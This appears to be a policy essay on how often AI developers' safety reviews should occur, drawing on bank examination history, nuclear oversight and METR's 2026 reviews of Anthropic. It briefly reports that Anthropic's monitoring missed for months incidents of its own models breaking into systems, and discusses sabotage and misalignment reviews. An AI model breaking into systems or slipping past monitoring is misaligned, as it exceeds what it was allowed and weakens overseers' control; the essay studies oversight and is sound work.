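The growth limit leaves out cost. If reviews were free, the best interval would be as short as possible. A simple rule for weighing the two uses three quantities:

- *c*, the cost of one review, including the developer's time;
- *λ*, the number of material changes per year;
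- *h*, the harm that each undetected change does per year until a review finds it.

Suppose that reviews happen every *T* years, that changes arrive at random, and that each review finds every change since the last one. Reviews then cost c/T a year. A change waits half an interval on average before a reviewer finds it, so it does harm worth hT/2. With λ changes a year, the total yearly cost is

C(T) = c/T + λhT/2.

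The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, so the cheapest interval is

T* = √(2c / (λh)).

As an invented example, suppose a review costs $1 million, a developer makes four material changes a year, and each undetected change causes $20 million of harm a year. Then T* is √(2/80), or about 0.16 years (1.9 months).

| Interval | Reviews, per year | Harm from waiting, per year | Total |
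|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $12.0m | $3.3m | $15.3m |
| 1.9 months | $6.3m | $6.3m | $12.6m |
| 3 months | $4.0m | $10.0m | $14.0m |
| 6 months | $2.0m | $20.0m | $22.0m |
| 12 months | $1.0m | $40.0m | $41.0m |

Quarterly reviews cost only about 11% more than reviews at the best interval, while annual reviews cost more than three times as much. With these numbers, an interval that is a little too short is safer than one that is much too long.

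The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate of change. If the developer made 16 material changes a year instead of four, the interval would halve, to just under one month. If the changes came twice as often, it would shrink by about 29%. The growth limit is stricter, because it halves the interval when the doubling time halves. The two rules agree if changes come twice as often and greater model capability makes each one twice as harmful, since *λh* is then four times as large. That is plausible for some dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, but nobody has measured it.

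### Where the cost rule fails

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when a reviewer finds the problem. This is roughly true of a broken filter, which staff can switch back on, but not of stolen model weights, which the thief still has after the review. When harm can't be undone, the important check comes before the event, such as before a developer releases a model or gives it new access, and more frequent reviews afterward are a poor replacement for that check.

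The value of *h* is also mostly a guess. Bank supervisors can at least look at what past failures cost the deposit insurance fund. For AI, two sensible people could disagree by a factor of 100. If *h* in the example were $2 million a year, the best interval would be six months, but if it were $200 million, it would be 18 days. The rule is therefore better for comparing two developers, or one developer at two dates, than for calculating how long the interval should be.

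Reviews also miss changes. If each review has an even chance of finding a given change, the average wait to find it rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals, and the best interval in the example falls from 1.9 months to 1.1. But reviewing more often helps only if a later review has a fresh chance of finding what the earlier one missed. If every review searches in the same wrong place, extra reviews add cost without finding the change.

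Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models is an example. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Greg Casar notes that one incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

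The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments of that model, in March and May, before anyone knew about the incident. Neither review set out to search those transcripts, so missing the incident was not careless. A third review of the same kind in June would probably have missed it too. A search of more records finally revealed it.

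### Count the delay inside the review

A review takes time to write, check and publish, and the developer keeps working in the meantime. Cole and Gunther distinguish the start of a bank examination, its end, and the "as of" date of the financial data behind the rating. The rating starts going out of date from the "as of" date. AI reviews should give an "as of" date too, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did by stating an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March.

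METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how long the delay can be. In the table, "growth" is how much time horizons increase during the delay if they double every 3.6 months.

| What METR reviewed | Date of the report or evidence | Review published | Delay | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days | 1.2 times |
| February Risk Report, automated research | February | 8 May | At least 69 days | At least 1.5 times |
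| August Risk Report, misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days | 1.8 times |
| August Risk Report, automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | 2.0 times |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research pace | October | 5 November | About 5 weeks at most | Up to 1.2 times |

The August report came out on 14 August but covered Anthropic's models only up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old. METR's second review of the report came slightly more than one doubling time after 15 July.

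That delay mattered because METR disagreed with Anthropic, and an early warning is less useful when it reaches the public almost four months late. SiliconANGLE reported that the August report put Anthropic's models below the company's threshold for concern about AI speeding up its own development, though with less confidence than before. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

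METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives its timeline in an appendix. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. A full draft followed on 14 April and the final versions on 27 April, and the review was published on 8 May. Anthropic therefore knew METR's main objections about six weeks before the public did. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by requiring the reviewer to send it the list of disagreements when the developer receives it.

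Part of METR's review was out of date by the time it appeared. It didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had introduced in April. It also assessed a short-term forecast. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of those three months had passed before METR published.

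The extra time did help METR reach a conclusion. The lowest answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. But evidence from public use accumulates only while people are exposed to the model, so if the conclusion had been wrong, they would have found out from the harm the model caused.

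Long delays are avoidable. METR (2026) reviewed the February sabotage report within a month, and published its assessment of Anthropic's research pace no more than about five weeks after the period it described, although that work involved extensive access to private data. The October review took longer, even though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on the company's internal report. Staff time and Anthropic's need to check the text before publication are more likely to explain the difference than the amount of evidence.

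### Fit the interval and the delay under one limit

Just before a new review appears, the newest published findings are as old as the interval plus the delay. If *L* is the delay in months, the growth limit becomes

T + L ≤ D × log₂ G.

With a twofold limit, the gap between reviews and the publication delay can total 3.6 months. A delay of 113 days is longer than that, so even continuous reviews would break the limit. With a one-month delay, the gap could be 2.6 months. A fourfold limit allows a total of 7.2 months, which leaves about three and a half months between reviews with the 113-day delay and just over six with the one-month delay. Publishing faster can therefore extend the gap by almost three months without making the findings any older, and it is probably cheaper than carrying out more reviews.

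Full reviews every three months are hard to imagine with today's staff. METR took nine weeks to review one section of one report, and a full review would cover many such subjects. Cost is another reason to review less often. If a full review cost $10 million instead of $1 million, with the other invented numbers unchanged, the best interval would be six months. METR raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, according to its list of updates. That would pay for seven full reviews at $10 million each and none of METR's other work, but reviewing five developers twice a year would require ten.

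Six months is therefore a reasonable longest gap between full reviews for now, provided that reviewers publish within about a month. The time horizon would grow just under fourfold before the next findings appeared, which is tolerable only if targeted reviews cover the largest changes in between. If publication took as long as it did for the second August review, the time horizon would grow about six and a half times. With annual reviews and a one-month delay, it would grow about twelve times. If the doubling time fell to two and a half months, limiting growth to fourfold would mean reviewing at least every four months and publishing within one.

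## Decide which developers are reviewed more often

Even with a six-month limit for everyone, some developers need to be reviewed more often than others. Since 1991, US law has set shorter examination cycles for some banks and longer ones for others. This is a useful model for AI because the law specifies exactly which conditions a bank must meet to be examined less often.

### How US law sorts banks

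The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires a federal agency to carry out a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. The interval can be extended to 18 months if the bank meets every condition in the table. The purpose of each condition is fairly clear, though the law doesn't state it.

| Condition for the 18-month gap | What it protects against |
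|---|---|
| Assets below a fixed limit, now $6 billion | A hidden problem at a bank whose failure would be very costly |
| Well capitalised | Losses between visits that exceed the bank's own cushion |
| Well managed and highly rated at the last examination | Trouble at a bank that already controls its risks badly |
| No formal enforcement proceeding or order | A known problem that the bank has not yet fixed |
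| No recent change of control | New owners who run the bank differently from the people the examiners assessed |

The size and capital conditions limit the damage if examiners miss something, while the rating and enforcement conditions make trouble less likely. The change-of-control condition guards against relying on a last rating that no longer describes the bank.

Strong capital does not offset an enforcement order, whereas it could under a points system. The 18 months is a maximum, so the agencies can examine a bank sooner. They can also save work by accepting a state's examination in place of every second federal one.

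### How the longer gap became normal

Congress has raised the size limit five times. It was $100 million in 1991, $250 million in 1994, $500 million in 2006, $1 billion in 2015 and $3 billion in 2018, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. A housing law doubled it to $6 billion in July 2026. The ICBA, a trade association of small banks, reports in *Housing bill with community bank reg relief title becomes law* (2026) that it had lobbied for the law's bank provisions and that the bill passed the Senate 85 to 5.

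The limit has therefore grown sixtyfold in 35 years, much faster than prices. If a threshold for AI developers were set in computing power or revenue, the companies just above it would probably also press to raise it.

The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026), a joint release from the three federal bank agencies, described the banks that would benefit as small, simple and low-risk. Gayed's *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* (2026) reports that the agencies expected about 188 more banks to become eligible for the 18-month exam cycle, for a total of 4,016. That is most of the country's banks, so what was an exception is now the usual cycle.

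Regulators have also narrowed what each examination must cover. From January 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped requiring examination tasks for banks with up to $30 billion in assets unless a law or regulation requires them. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025) lists the tasks affected, which include a fair-lending assessment in every cycle and a quarterly check on whether banks have fixed earlier problems. Examiners can still do this work when they think the risk justifies it, and they still monitor each bank every quarter, with particular attention to growth.

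In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) directed examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, announced limits on the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). A legal maximum on the time between examinations keeps them regular but doesn't stop regulators from making them less thorough. A review schedule for AI developers should therefore set the minimum that a full review must cover, as well as when it happens.

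### What happened when examinations became rarer

It is too early to see the effects of these changes, but US regulators made much larger cuts in the 1980s. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter in its history of that decade's banking crises, describes what followed.

In the mid-to-late 1970s, regulators began to rely more on computer analysis of banks' own reports. By 1985 the FDIC allowed 36 months between examinations of banks rated 1 or 2, and up to five years if they had less than $300 million in assets. Hiring freezes also reduced the number of examiners. Between 1979 and 1984 the FDIC lost 19% of its field examiners and the OCC lost 20%. The number of problem banks, those rated 4 or 5, rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985.

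| Rating | Average gap in 1979, days | In 1986 | In 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 392 | 845 | 380 |
| 2 | 396 | 656 | 357 |
| 3 | 338 | 407 | 296 |
| 4 | 285 | 363 | 279 |
| 5 (worst) | 257 | 313 | 245 |
| All banks | 379 | 609 | 354 |

Regulators had meant to move examiners from sound banks to troubled ones. Sound banks lost the most attention, but the worst banks also waited 22% longer between examinations in 1986 than in 1979. Between 1980 and 1986, the gaps between examinations grew at all three federal agencies, by about 45% at the OCC, 37% at the FDIC and 27% at the Federal Reserve, which had cut back least. If an AI regulator introduces tiers while losing reviewers, even the developers in its top tier may wait longer between reviews.

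From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 banks failed or needed FDIC assistance. Two years before failing, 565 of them still had a rating of 1 or 2. The FDIC looked for the reasons:

- 194 had ratings that were already more than a year old;
- 62 belonged to two large Texas groups and failed when their lead banks collapsed;
- 25 failed because the FDIC charged them for losses at sister banks;
- 24 failures involved fraud, which examiners had no training to uncover.

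That left 260 banks, or 16% of all failures, that examiners had visited within the previous year and rated as sound. More frequent visits could have helped with the 194 old ratings, but the 260 cases show that a recent good rating can also be wrong.

The FDIC called the staff cuts "a public policy failure". It also conceded that nobody could prove more examinations would have reduced the losses. Oil and property prices fell in the same years, and many banks would have failed anyway. The cuts were deepest in the hardest-hit places. In Texas, the number of examinations halved between 1983 and 1985, when the state's economy was changing fastest.

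Rebuilding the staff was slow because training a new examiner takes three to five years. From 1986 to 1992, about half of the FDIC's supervisory staff were assistants with less than three years' experience. The agency also lent experienced examiners from the Northeast, where banks looked healthy, to regions in crisis. Those examiners spent about a quarter of their time away, and then New England's banks got into trouble too. An AI regulator that moves its few experts to the most worrying developer could similarly leave too few to review the others.

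### The office that moved to Dallas

The move of a supervisory office in the same period gives better evidence of cause and effect. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) studies savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans and were supervised by twelve regional offices. In September 1983, the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, largely because Dallas had a better airport.

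The move was quick and the relocation packages were small, so 37 of the 48 staff in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who moved were field supervisors. They split nearly 500 thrifts between them, although in later years a supervisor normally had no more than three. The number of examinations also fell and did not recover until 1986. Early that year, ten other districts lent a total of 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week round of examinations.

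The reason for the move had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts. This matters because supervisors normally pay more attention to troubled firms, which can make supervision look as if it causes trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche could instead compare thrifts that lost their supervisors by chance with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same federal rules. They measured the share of each thrift's assets in risky property investments, mainly commercial property and construction loans, and calculated

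effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in other districts).

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected thrifts across the country, such as interest rates. This works only if the two groups' risky investments would have changed in the same way without the move. Those investments had followed similar paths before it.

The share of risky investments rose by about 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after allowing for differences between thrifts and local economies. The share had been about 7.5% at the end of 1982, so the extra increase was roughly half that level or more. The difference was over 7 points by the end of 1985 and stopped growing once the borrowed staff arrived. Thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could wipe out many thrifts.

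The obvious rival explanation is the Texas oil boom. Kandrac and Schlusche tested it in several ways:

- They compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state produced much oil, and still found the effect.
- They compared the district with other oil states and found an effect of similar size.
- They compared Texas with the rest of the district and found no difference.
- They repeated the analysis on similar commercial banks in the same places, which had different supervisors, and found almost no effect.

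The cost of a failure, as a share of the thrift's assets, was also 48 percentage points higher in the Dallas district than elsewhere, or about 30 points higher after similar adjustments. Failed thrifts there were about three times as likely to have been short of capital a year earlier, which suggests that supervisors closed them late. This evidence is weaker because too few thrifts had failed before the move to allow a before-and-after comparison.

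The study also depends on one event in one district. Kandrac and Schlusche grouped thrifts by county to calculate the uncertainty, but the same move affected every county in the district, so the results may be less certain than they look. The end of the extra risk-taking is harder to interpret than its start because the wider system of thrift supervision also began to change around 1986.

The study's main limitation for scheduling AI reviews is that the district lost almost all its supervision. It shows that firms may take more risk when oversight collapses, but not how much difference an extra two or three months between reviews would make.

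### Evidence from smaller differences in attention

Kandrac and Schlusche summarise two studies of less drastic differences. In one, Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu (2014) used a jump in examination frequency created by the legal rules. A well-run bank just under the size limit can wait 18 months between examinations, while a nearly identical bank just above it is examined every year. They found that banks examined more often had lower loan losses and fewer overdue loans. This is the closest evidence to the decision a scheduler faces, but it covers only banks near the limit. Some banks may also grow more slowly to stay under the limit, which would make the two groups less alike.

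Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2016) found in records of supervisors' hours that supervisors appear to spend extra time on the largest banks in each region, even though a bank that ranks near the top in one region might not in another. Banks that received more attention for this reason had fewer overdue loans but kept similar reserves against losses, which suggests that they were more cautious. However, a bank that dominates its region may differ in other ways from a bank of the same size elsewhere. The extra hours could also reflect longer visits as well as more frequent ones.

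All three studies suggest that closer oversight restrains banks, and two of them concern ordinary differences between supervised banks. It is reasonable to expect closer oversight to restrain AI developers too, but nobody can infer the size of that effect from banking.

### Test the criteria on three developers

The likely criteria for sorting AI developers are capability, internal deployment, security, past findings and speed of growth. The three invented developers below show how each criterion would work.

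| | Alder | Brook | Corrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in January | 24 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| Internal deployment | Agents do most of the research | A few coding tools | Agents do some of the research |
| Security | Strong | Weak, with a theft last year | No outsider has tested it |
| Past findings | Two clean reviews | One serious finding still open | No reviews yet |
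| Yearly revenue | $40 billion | $3 billion | $200 million |

*Capability* is the closest counterpart to a bank's size, because it limits how much harm a mistake could do. In January, Alder ranks first and Corrin last. But Corrin overtakes Brook in less than three months and reaches Alder's January level in four. By July, the horizons are about 76 hours for Alder, 22 for Brook and 48 for Corrin. A regulator that sorted developers by capability once a year would have Corrin in the wrong tier for most of the year.

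The threshold should probably be a fixed level of dangerous ability rather than a developer's distance from the leader. A model that can break into hospital networks is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. The regulator could raise the level if defences improve, but it should have to publish evidence for doing so, given how far the bank limit has moved.

*Internal deployment* also puts Alder first. Its agents speed up research and may have access to the company's most sensitive systems. A regulator would need the developer to report how many agents it runs and what they can do without approval.

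*Security* puts Brook first. If someone steals a model, the developer's safeguards no longer control who uses it. Weak security matters more when the models are powerful, so this criterion works best combined with capability. *Past findings* also put Brook first, but Corrin can't be ranked on them because it has no record.

*Speed of growth* is the only criterion that clearly picks out Corrin. The FDIC's history gives a reason to take it seriously. Rapid growth had been a warning sign before earlier bank failures, but examiners generally ignored it in their ratings while a bank was still performing well. For AI, a doubling time based on only two models could be badly wrong, so a regulator should also look at slower-moving signs, such as how much computing power the developer has bought.

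Revenue is in the table because California uses it. Corrin earns less than $500 million a year, so most of SB 53's timing rules would not apply to it, however strong its models became. Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI model could do, unlike a bank's assets, which are a fair measure of what the bank could lose.

### Match the extra review to the reason for it

The regulator could score each developer from 1 to 5 on every criterion, where 5 is the most worrying, and average the scores. Alder might plausibly score 5, 5, 1, 1 and 3; Brook 3, 1, 5, 5 and 1; and Corrin 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Their averages would be 3.0, 3.0 and 3.2, which are almost the same even though the developers have very different problems.

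The bank method would instead move a developer to the shorter cycle if it failed any one condition. All three developers would fail at least one, so all three would be reviewed equally often. If the shorter cycle were three months, the regulator would have to do 12 full reviews a year.

A better approach is to use extra full reviews only when the problem could be anywhere in the company, and targeted reviews when the regulator already knows where to look. The limit on growth from the previous section can set the gap between full reviews, using each developer's own doubling time. With a fourfold limit and one month to publish, the longest gap is

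T = 2D − 1 months.

This gives 6.2 months for Alder, 13 for Brook and 3 for Corrin. Brook still gets a full review every six months because that is the longest interval allowed for any developer.

| Developer | Full review | Extra targeted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Every 6 months | Internal deployment, every 2 months |
| Brook | Every 6 months | Security, every 3 months until two visits in a row confirm the fix |
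| Corrin | Every 3 months | Capability, after each large training run |

This schedule needs eight full reviews a year instead of 12. Corrin gets the most full reviews because it is changing fastest and nobody has reviewed it before. It could move to a full review every six months after a year if its growth slowed and the reviews found nothing serious. Alder could do the most damage, so it gets the most frequent targeted reviews and is also the strongest candidate for on-site reviewers.

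### Give less credit for a good record

The bank rule allows a longer gap between examinations after good conduct. This is sensible for a stable bank because many of its loans last for years, so much of what the examiners checked is still there at the next visit. Between 1980 and 1994, examiners lowered fewer than 15% of ratings in an average year. But a good record was a less reliable guide in a crisis. In the Southwest from 1985 to 1989, examiners lowered the ratings of 34% of the banks they visited.

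If each material change at a company has a 15% chance of overturning the last review's conclusion, that conclusion has an 85% chance of still being right after one change, 52% (0.85⁴) after four, and 7% after 16. The 15% is borrowed from banking for illustration, and real changes are not independent, but an equally good review still loses value faster at a company that changes more often.

The bank rule's change-of-control condition rests on a principle that should also apply to AI developers. A bank with new owners can lose its longer gap between reviews, even if its rating was excellent, because that rating described the bank under different control. Similarly, findings about an old model's behavior may not apply to a newly trained one. Alder's two clean reviews don't show that its next model will be honest or that its current safeguards will keep working.

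Other parts of the record stay useful for longer. A company that protected its model weights well last year, reported its own mistakes and fixed problems on time will probably do so again under the same managers. Reviewers could therefore spend less time on security and management at Alder and more on its new models. This rewards good conduct without making reviews less frequent. Alder should lose these lighter checks if its management changes or a reviewer finds that it withheld information.

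### Is bank supervision the right model?

The main reason to supervise AI developers the way banks are supervised is that many of the risks come from the company rather than any single model. Bank examiners assess a whole bank because its management and controls affect every loan. Similarly, a weak security team puts all of a developer's models at risk. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, because its stricter duties apply only to large companies.

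A supervisor that visits several developers can compare them. If it finds that one company's monitoring misses a certain kind of break-in, it can check the others within days. Developers are unlikely to share such failures freely with competitors. US law lets the FDIC charge a bank for the cost of examining it, and a similar charge could fund reviews of AI developers without leaving evaluators dependent on donations or on each developer's goodwill.

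Reviews of frontier AI developers are better compared with the supervision of the largest banks than with the 18-month cycle, because the largest banks are also few and unlike one another. The OCC gave the 11 largest closer, more continuous attention in the 1980s. But with thousands of banks in total, examiners can compare each one with its peers, learn on small banks before they supervise large ones, and study hundreds of failures. AI reviewers have only a handful of companies and no comparable failures to learn from. They may also grow too close to the people they review.

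The lack of a capital ratio is a more serious problem, because AI developers have no equivalent of the capital that lets a well-capitalised bank absorb some mistakes its examiners miss. The nearest thing would be the margin between what a model can do and what its safeguards have withstood in tests, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A review schedule for AI developers therefore can't copy the condition that makes a longer gap between reviews safest for banks.

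Close supervision could also push risky work elsewhere. In the *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), the head of the OCC told Congress that heavy regulation after 2008 had driven financial activity to where regulators could see less of it. He said it had also harmed small banks, whose numbers had fallen by half, though he did not separate the effect of examinations from other causes. AI research could likewise move to smaller companies or other countries. That risk is a good reason to include fast-growing newcomers such as Corrin, though it does little to justify supervising Alder less closely.

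The main difference between banks and AI developers is deposit insurance. The FDIC protects depositors when a bank fails, which gives the government a clear reason to inspect the bank's books. AI developers have no such guarantee, but neither do airlines or nuclear plants, and governments inspect those because an accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The same argument applies to AI, especially to harms too large for any developer to pay for.

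Deposit insurance also makes the evidence from banking harder to apply to AI developers. Thrifts in the Dallas district could gamble with insured deposits, knowing that the insurance fund would bear much of the loss. AI developers have a different motive for taking risks, which is that they gain from being first while outsiders bear part of the harm. Supervision might therefore restrain them more or less than it restrained the thrifts.

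Finally, bank supervisors can threaten to end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive without. Of the 2,398 formal safety actions the FDIC brought between 1980 and 1995, 394 were proceedings to do this. An AI supervisor would need some other way to make its reviews matter. The nearest equivalent is probably the EU AI Office's power, in serious cases, to ask a developer to withdraw a model.

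## Choose the signals that bring a review forward

A trigger can bring the next review forward only if it responds to signals that appear early and are usually accurate. Bank supervisors have been looking for such signals since 1975, when they began using computers to search banks' reported figures for signs of trouble.

### How bank supervisors use reported figures

The OCC set up the first of these systems to flag banks with unusual figures after two large national banks failed in 1973 and 1974. According to the FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, another chapter of its history of the 1980s crises, supervisors can respond to a warning by bringing the bank's next examination forward or by first asking the bank to explain its figures.

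Regulators also used the computers to justify fewer visits. Examinations of national banks fell from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977. In its own history, the OCC concedes that by the end of the 1980s it was clear that off-site monitoring could complement examinations but not replace them.

A bank's reported figures don't measure how well it is managed, and their accuracy depends on examiners correcting them. The FDIC found that warning models based on these figures therefore predict less well as the time between examinations grows. This means that adding triggers can't make up for a baseline interval that is too long.

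The choice of figures determines how early a warning comes, because signs of risk-taking can appear years before signs of damage. FDIC researchers compared banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982 the two groups looked almost equally healthy, with capital of 8.3% and 8.8% of assets. But the banks that later failed had already lent out 60% of their assets, compared with 50% at the survivors.

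The FDIC built its Growth Monitoring System in the mid-1980s to catch this early stage. Regulators had noticed that failing banks often went through up to two years of rapid lending, then a year or two of worsening loans, then a final crisis. The system works in four steps:

1. It measures how fast a bank's assets and loans are growing, along with three ratios that cover its lending, its less stable funding and its capital.
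2. It ranks the bank on each measure against similar banks, using 25 peer groups.
3. It combines the rankings into one score, in which asset growth has the most weight.
4. Among banks that grew by at least 5% in the quarter, it flags roughly the top 5% of scores for an analyst to check.

### How often the warnings were right

The FDIC tested the system by ranking 14,669 banks by their December 1984 growth scores and following them until 1995. A score with no predictive value would have put about 10% of the failures in the highest-scoring tenth of banks.

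| When the bank failed | All banks | In the highest-scoring tenth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 245 | 15 | 6% |
| In years 3 to 5 | 544 | 114 | 21% |
| Later | 350 | 69 | 20% |
| Never | 13,530 | 1,269 | 9% |

The score was about twice as good as chance at finding banks that would fail in three to five years, but worse than chance at finding those that would fail within two. Most banks with scores in the top tenth never failed. High scores were not consistently related to rating changes at the next examination, so an examiner who arrived early would often have found a profitable bank with nothing obviously wrong. Managers usually answered questions about the growth by pointing to their excellent earnings.

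In a second, broader test, FDIC researchers flagged the fifth of banks that had lent out the largest share of their assets in 1988. They also flagged the most profitable fifth, because high profits can come from risky loans. Together, the two groups included 80% of the banks that failed four or five years later, but also 35% of all the banks in the study. About 97% of the flagged banks survived.

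Some signals stopped working, and others had never measured what the researchers thought they did. Heavy use of large deposits looked like a good predictor, but the researchers dropped it when they noticed that it mostly identified banks in Texas, where the law restricted branches. Among the banks that had lent the most, the best second signal was fee income in 1982, asset growth in 1984, profitability in 1986 and salaries in 1988. A fixed list of triggers for AI developers would probably go out of date even faster.

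A panel in the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* also pointed out that bank regulators had never settled whether off-site monitoring should forecast the next year's bank failures or more distant ones. The two purposes need different data. An AI regulator should decide whether each trigger is meant to detect a change that has already happened or predict one.

### What examiners add to the figures

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tested how much examiners add to existing data, which bears on whether better data could replace visits. They used 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, if its shares traded publicly, its market data. These predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings.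 That overstates how well public data alone predicts ratings, because the previous rating came from an earlier examination.

They then found that examiners departed from the predictions by an average of 0.22 of a grade on a five-grade scale. Examiners who worked off-site departed about 12% less than those who visited, and examiners based more than 50 miles away departed about 15% less than those within 25 miles. Visits made the most difference at private companies and little at publicly traded ones, where investors and analysts already produce a lot of information.

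Even publicly traded AI developers resemble the private companies in the study, because accounts and share prices reveal little about how a model behaves. The study therefore suggests that visiting developers would uncover information that their reports leave out.

But a rating further from the prediction isn't always a better judgement, because some examiners were stricter than others. When Beyhaghi and colleagues compared ratings of the same company by different examiners, the effect of distance remained but the effect of visits became weaker. Companies that received a rating one grade tougher than predicted cut their assets by 5.9%. This shows that ratings matter, but not that the examiners were right, because a poor rating can itself restrict what a company may do.

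Examiners' standards also changed over time. Ratings were most lenient, by 0.28 of a grade, during the 2007–09 financial crisis, strictest in 2014, and lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. This is a good reason to write triggers down in advance, since a fixed threshold does not loosen when everyone feels confident.

### Fixed levels of inspection at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took this idea further in its Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000. Every plant receives a baseline programme of inspections, whatever its record. Each quarter, the operator also reports a set of performance indicators, and the NRC uses published thresholds to assign each indicator a colour.

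One indicator is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (a little under a year). Up to three shutdowns is rated green, more than three white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red. Inspectors' findings get the same colours, based mostly on how much the problem they found raised the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC combines the colours to place the plant at one of five levels.

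| Level | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result, or several white ones in the same area | A broader inspection, including whether the problem extends further |
| 4 | One red result, or several yellow ones | A long inspection of the whole plant and its management |
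| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

This has two advantages over the bank systems. An operator knows in advance what each result will trigger, and stronger evidence brings a larger response, so a weak warning leads to a small inspection rather than a large one or none.

The limits of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) oversight system became clear in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's indicators had been green because none of them measured corrosion there. The NRC can also grade a finding by the chance of core damage, because engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail. An AI regulator would find this harder because nobody has a comparable model of how an AI developer could cause a catastrophe.

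### Nine signals from AI developers

The existing laws and company policies already use some of the signals in this table as triggers.

| Signal | What it detects | How early | Who has the data | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A run that could produce a stronger model | Weeks or months before the model exists | Developer; partly its cloud supplier | Split one run into several |
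| Benchmark jump | Greater ability on the tested tasks | After training, often before release | Developer, then outside testers | Test with a poor scaffold |
| Further training | New abilities in an existing model | When the training starts | Developer | Make many small updates |
| Wider internal deployment or new permissions | More ways for the same model to do harm | Before the change, if it needs approval | Developer | Call the change a trial |
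| Share of research done by AI | Faster progress to come | Possibly months ahead | Developer | Choose a flattering measure |
| Incidents and near misses | Safeguards that failed | After the event, sometimes by months | Developer; sometimes the victim | Search less |
| Security breaches | Theft, or weak defences | After the event | Developer; sometimes the police or a supplier | Delay confirming the breach |
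| Departures of safety staff | Lost expertise or an internal dispute | Unpredictable | Partly public | Change job titles; restrict what leavers can say |
| Missed commitments | Weak management or pressure to hurry | On the due date | Public, if the commitment was | Set vague dates or rewrite the commitment |

*Training compute* gives the earliest warning, and a cloud supplier can help confirm the figure. But it misses progress from better methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. A compute trigger alone would have missed that acceleration.

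*Benchmark jumps* measure ability more directly, but individual tests stop showing progress as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A trigger that required a five-point rise over GPT-4.1's score could therefore never have gone off.

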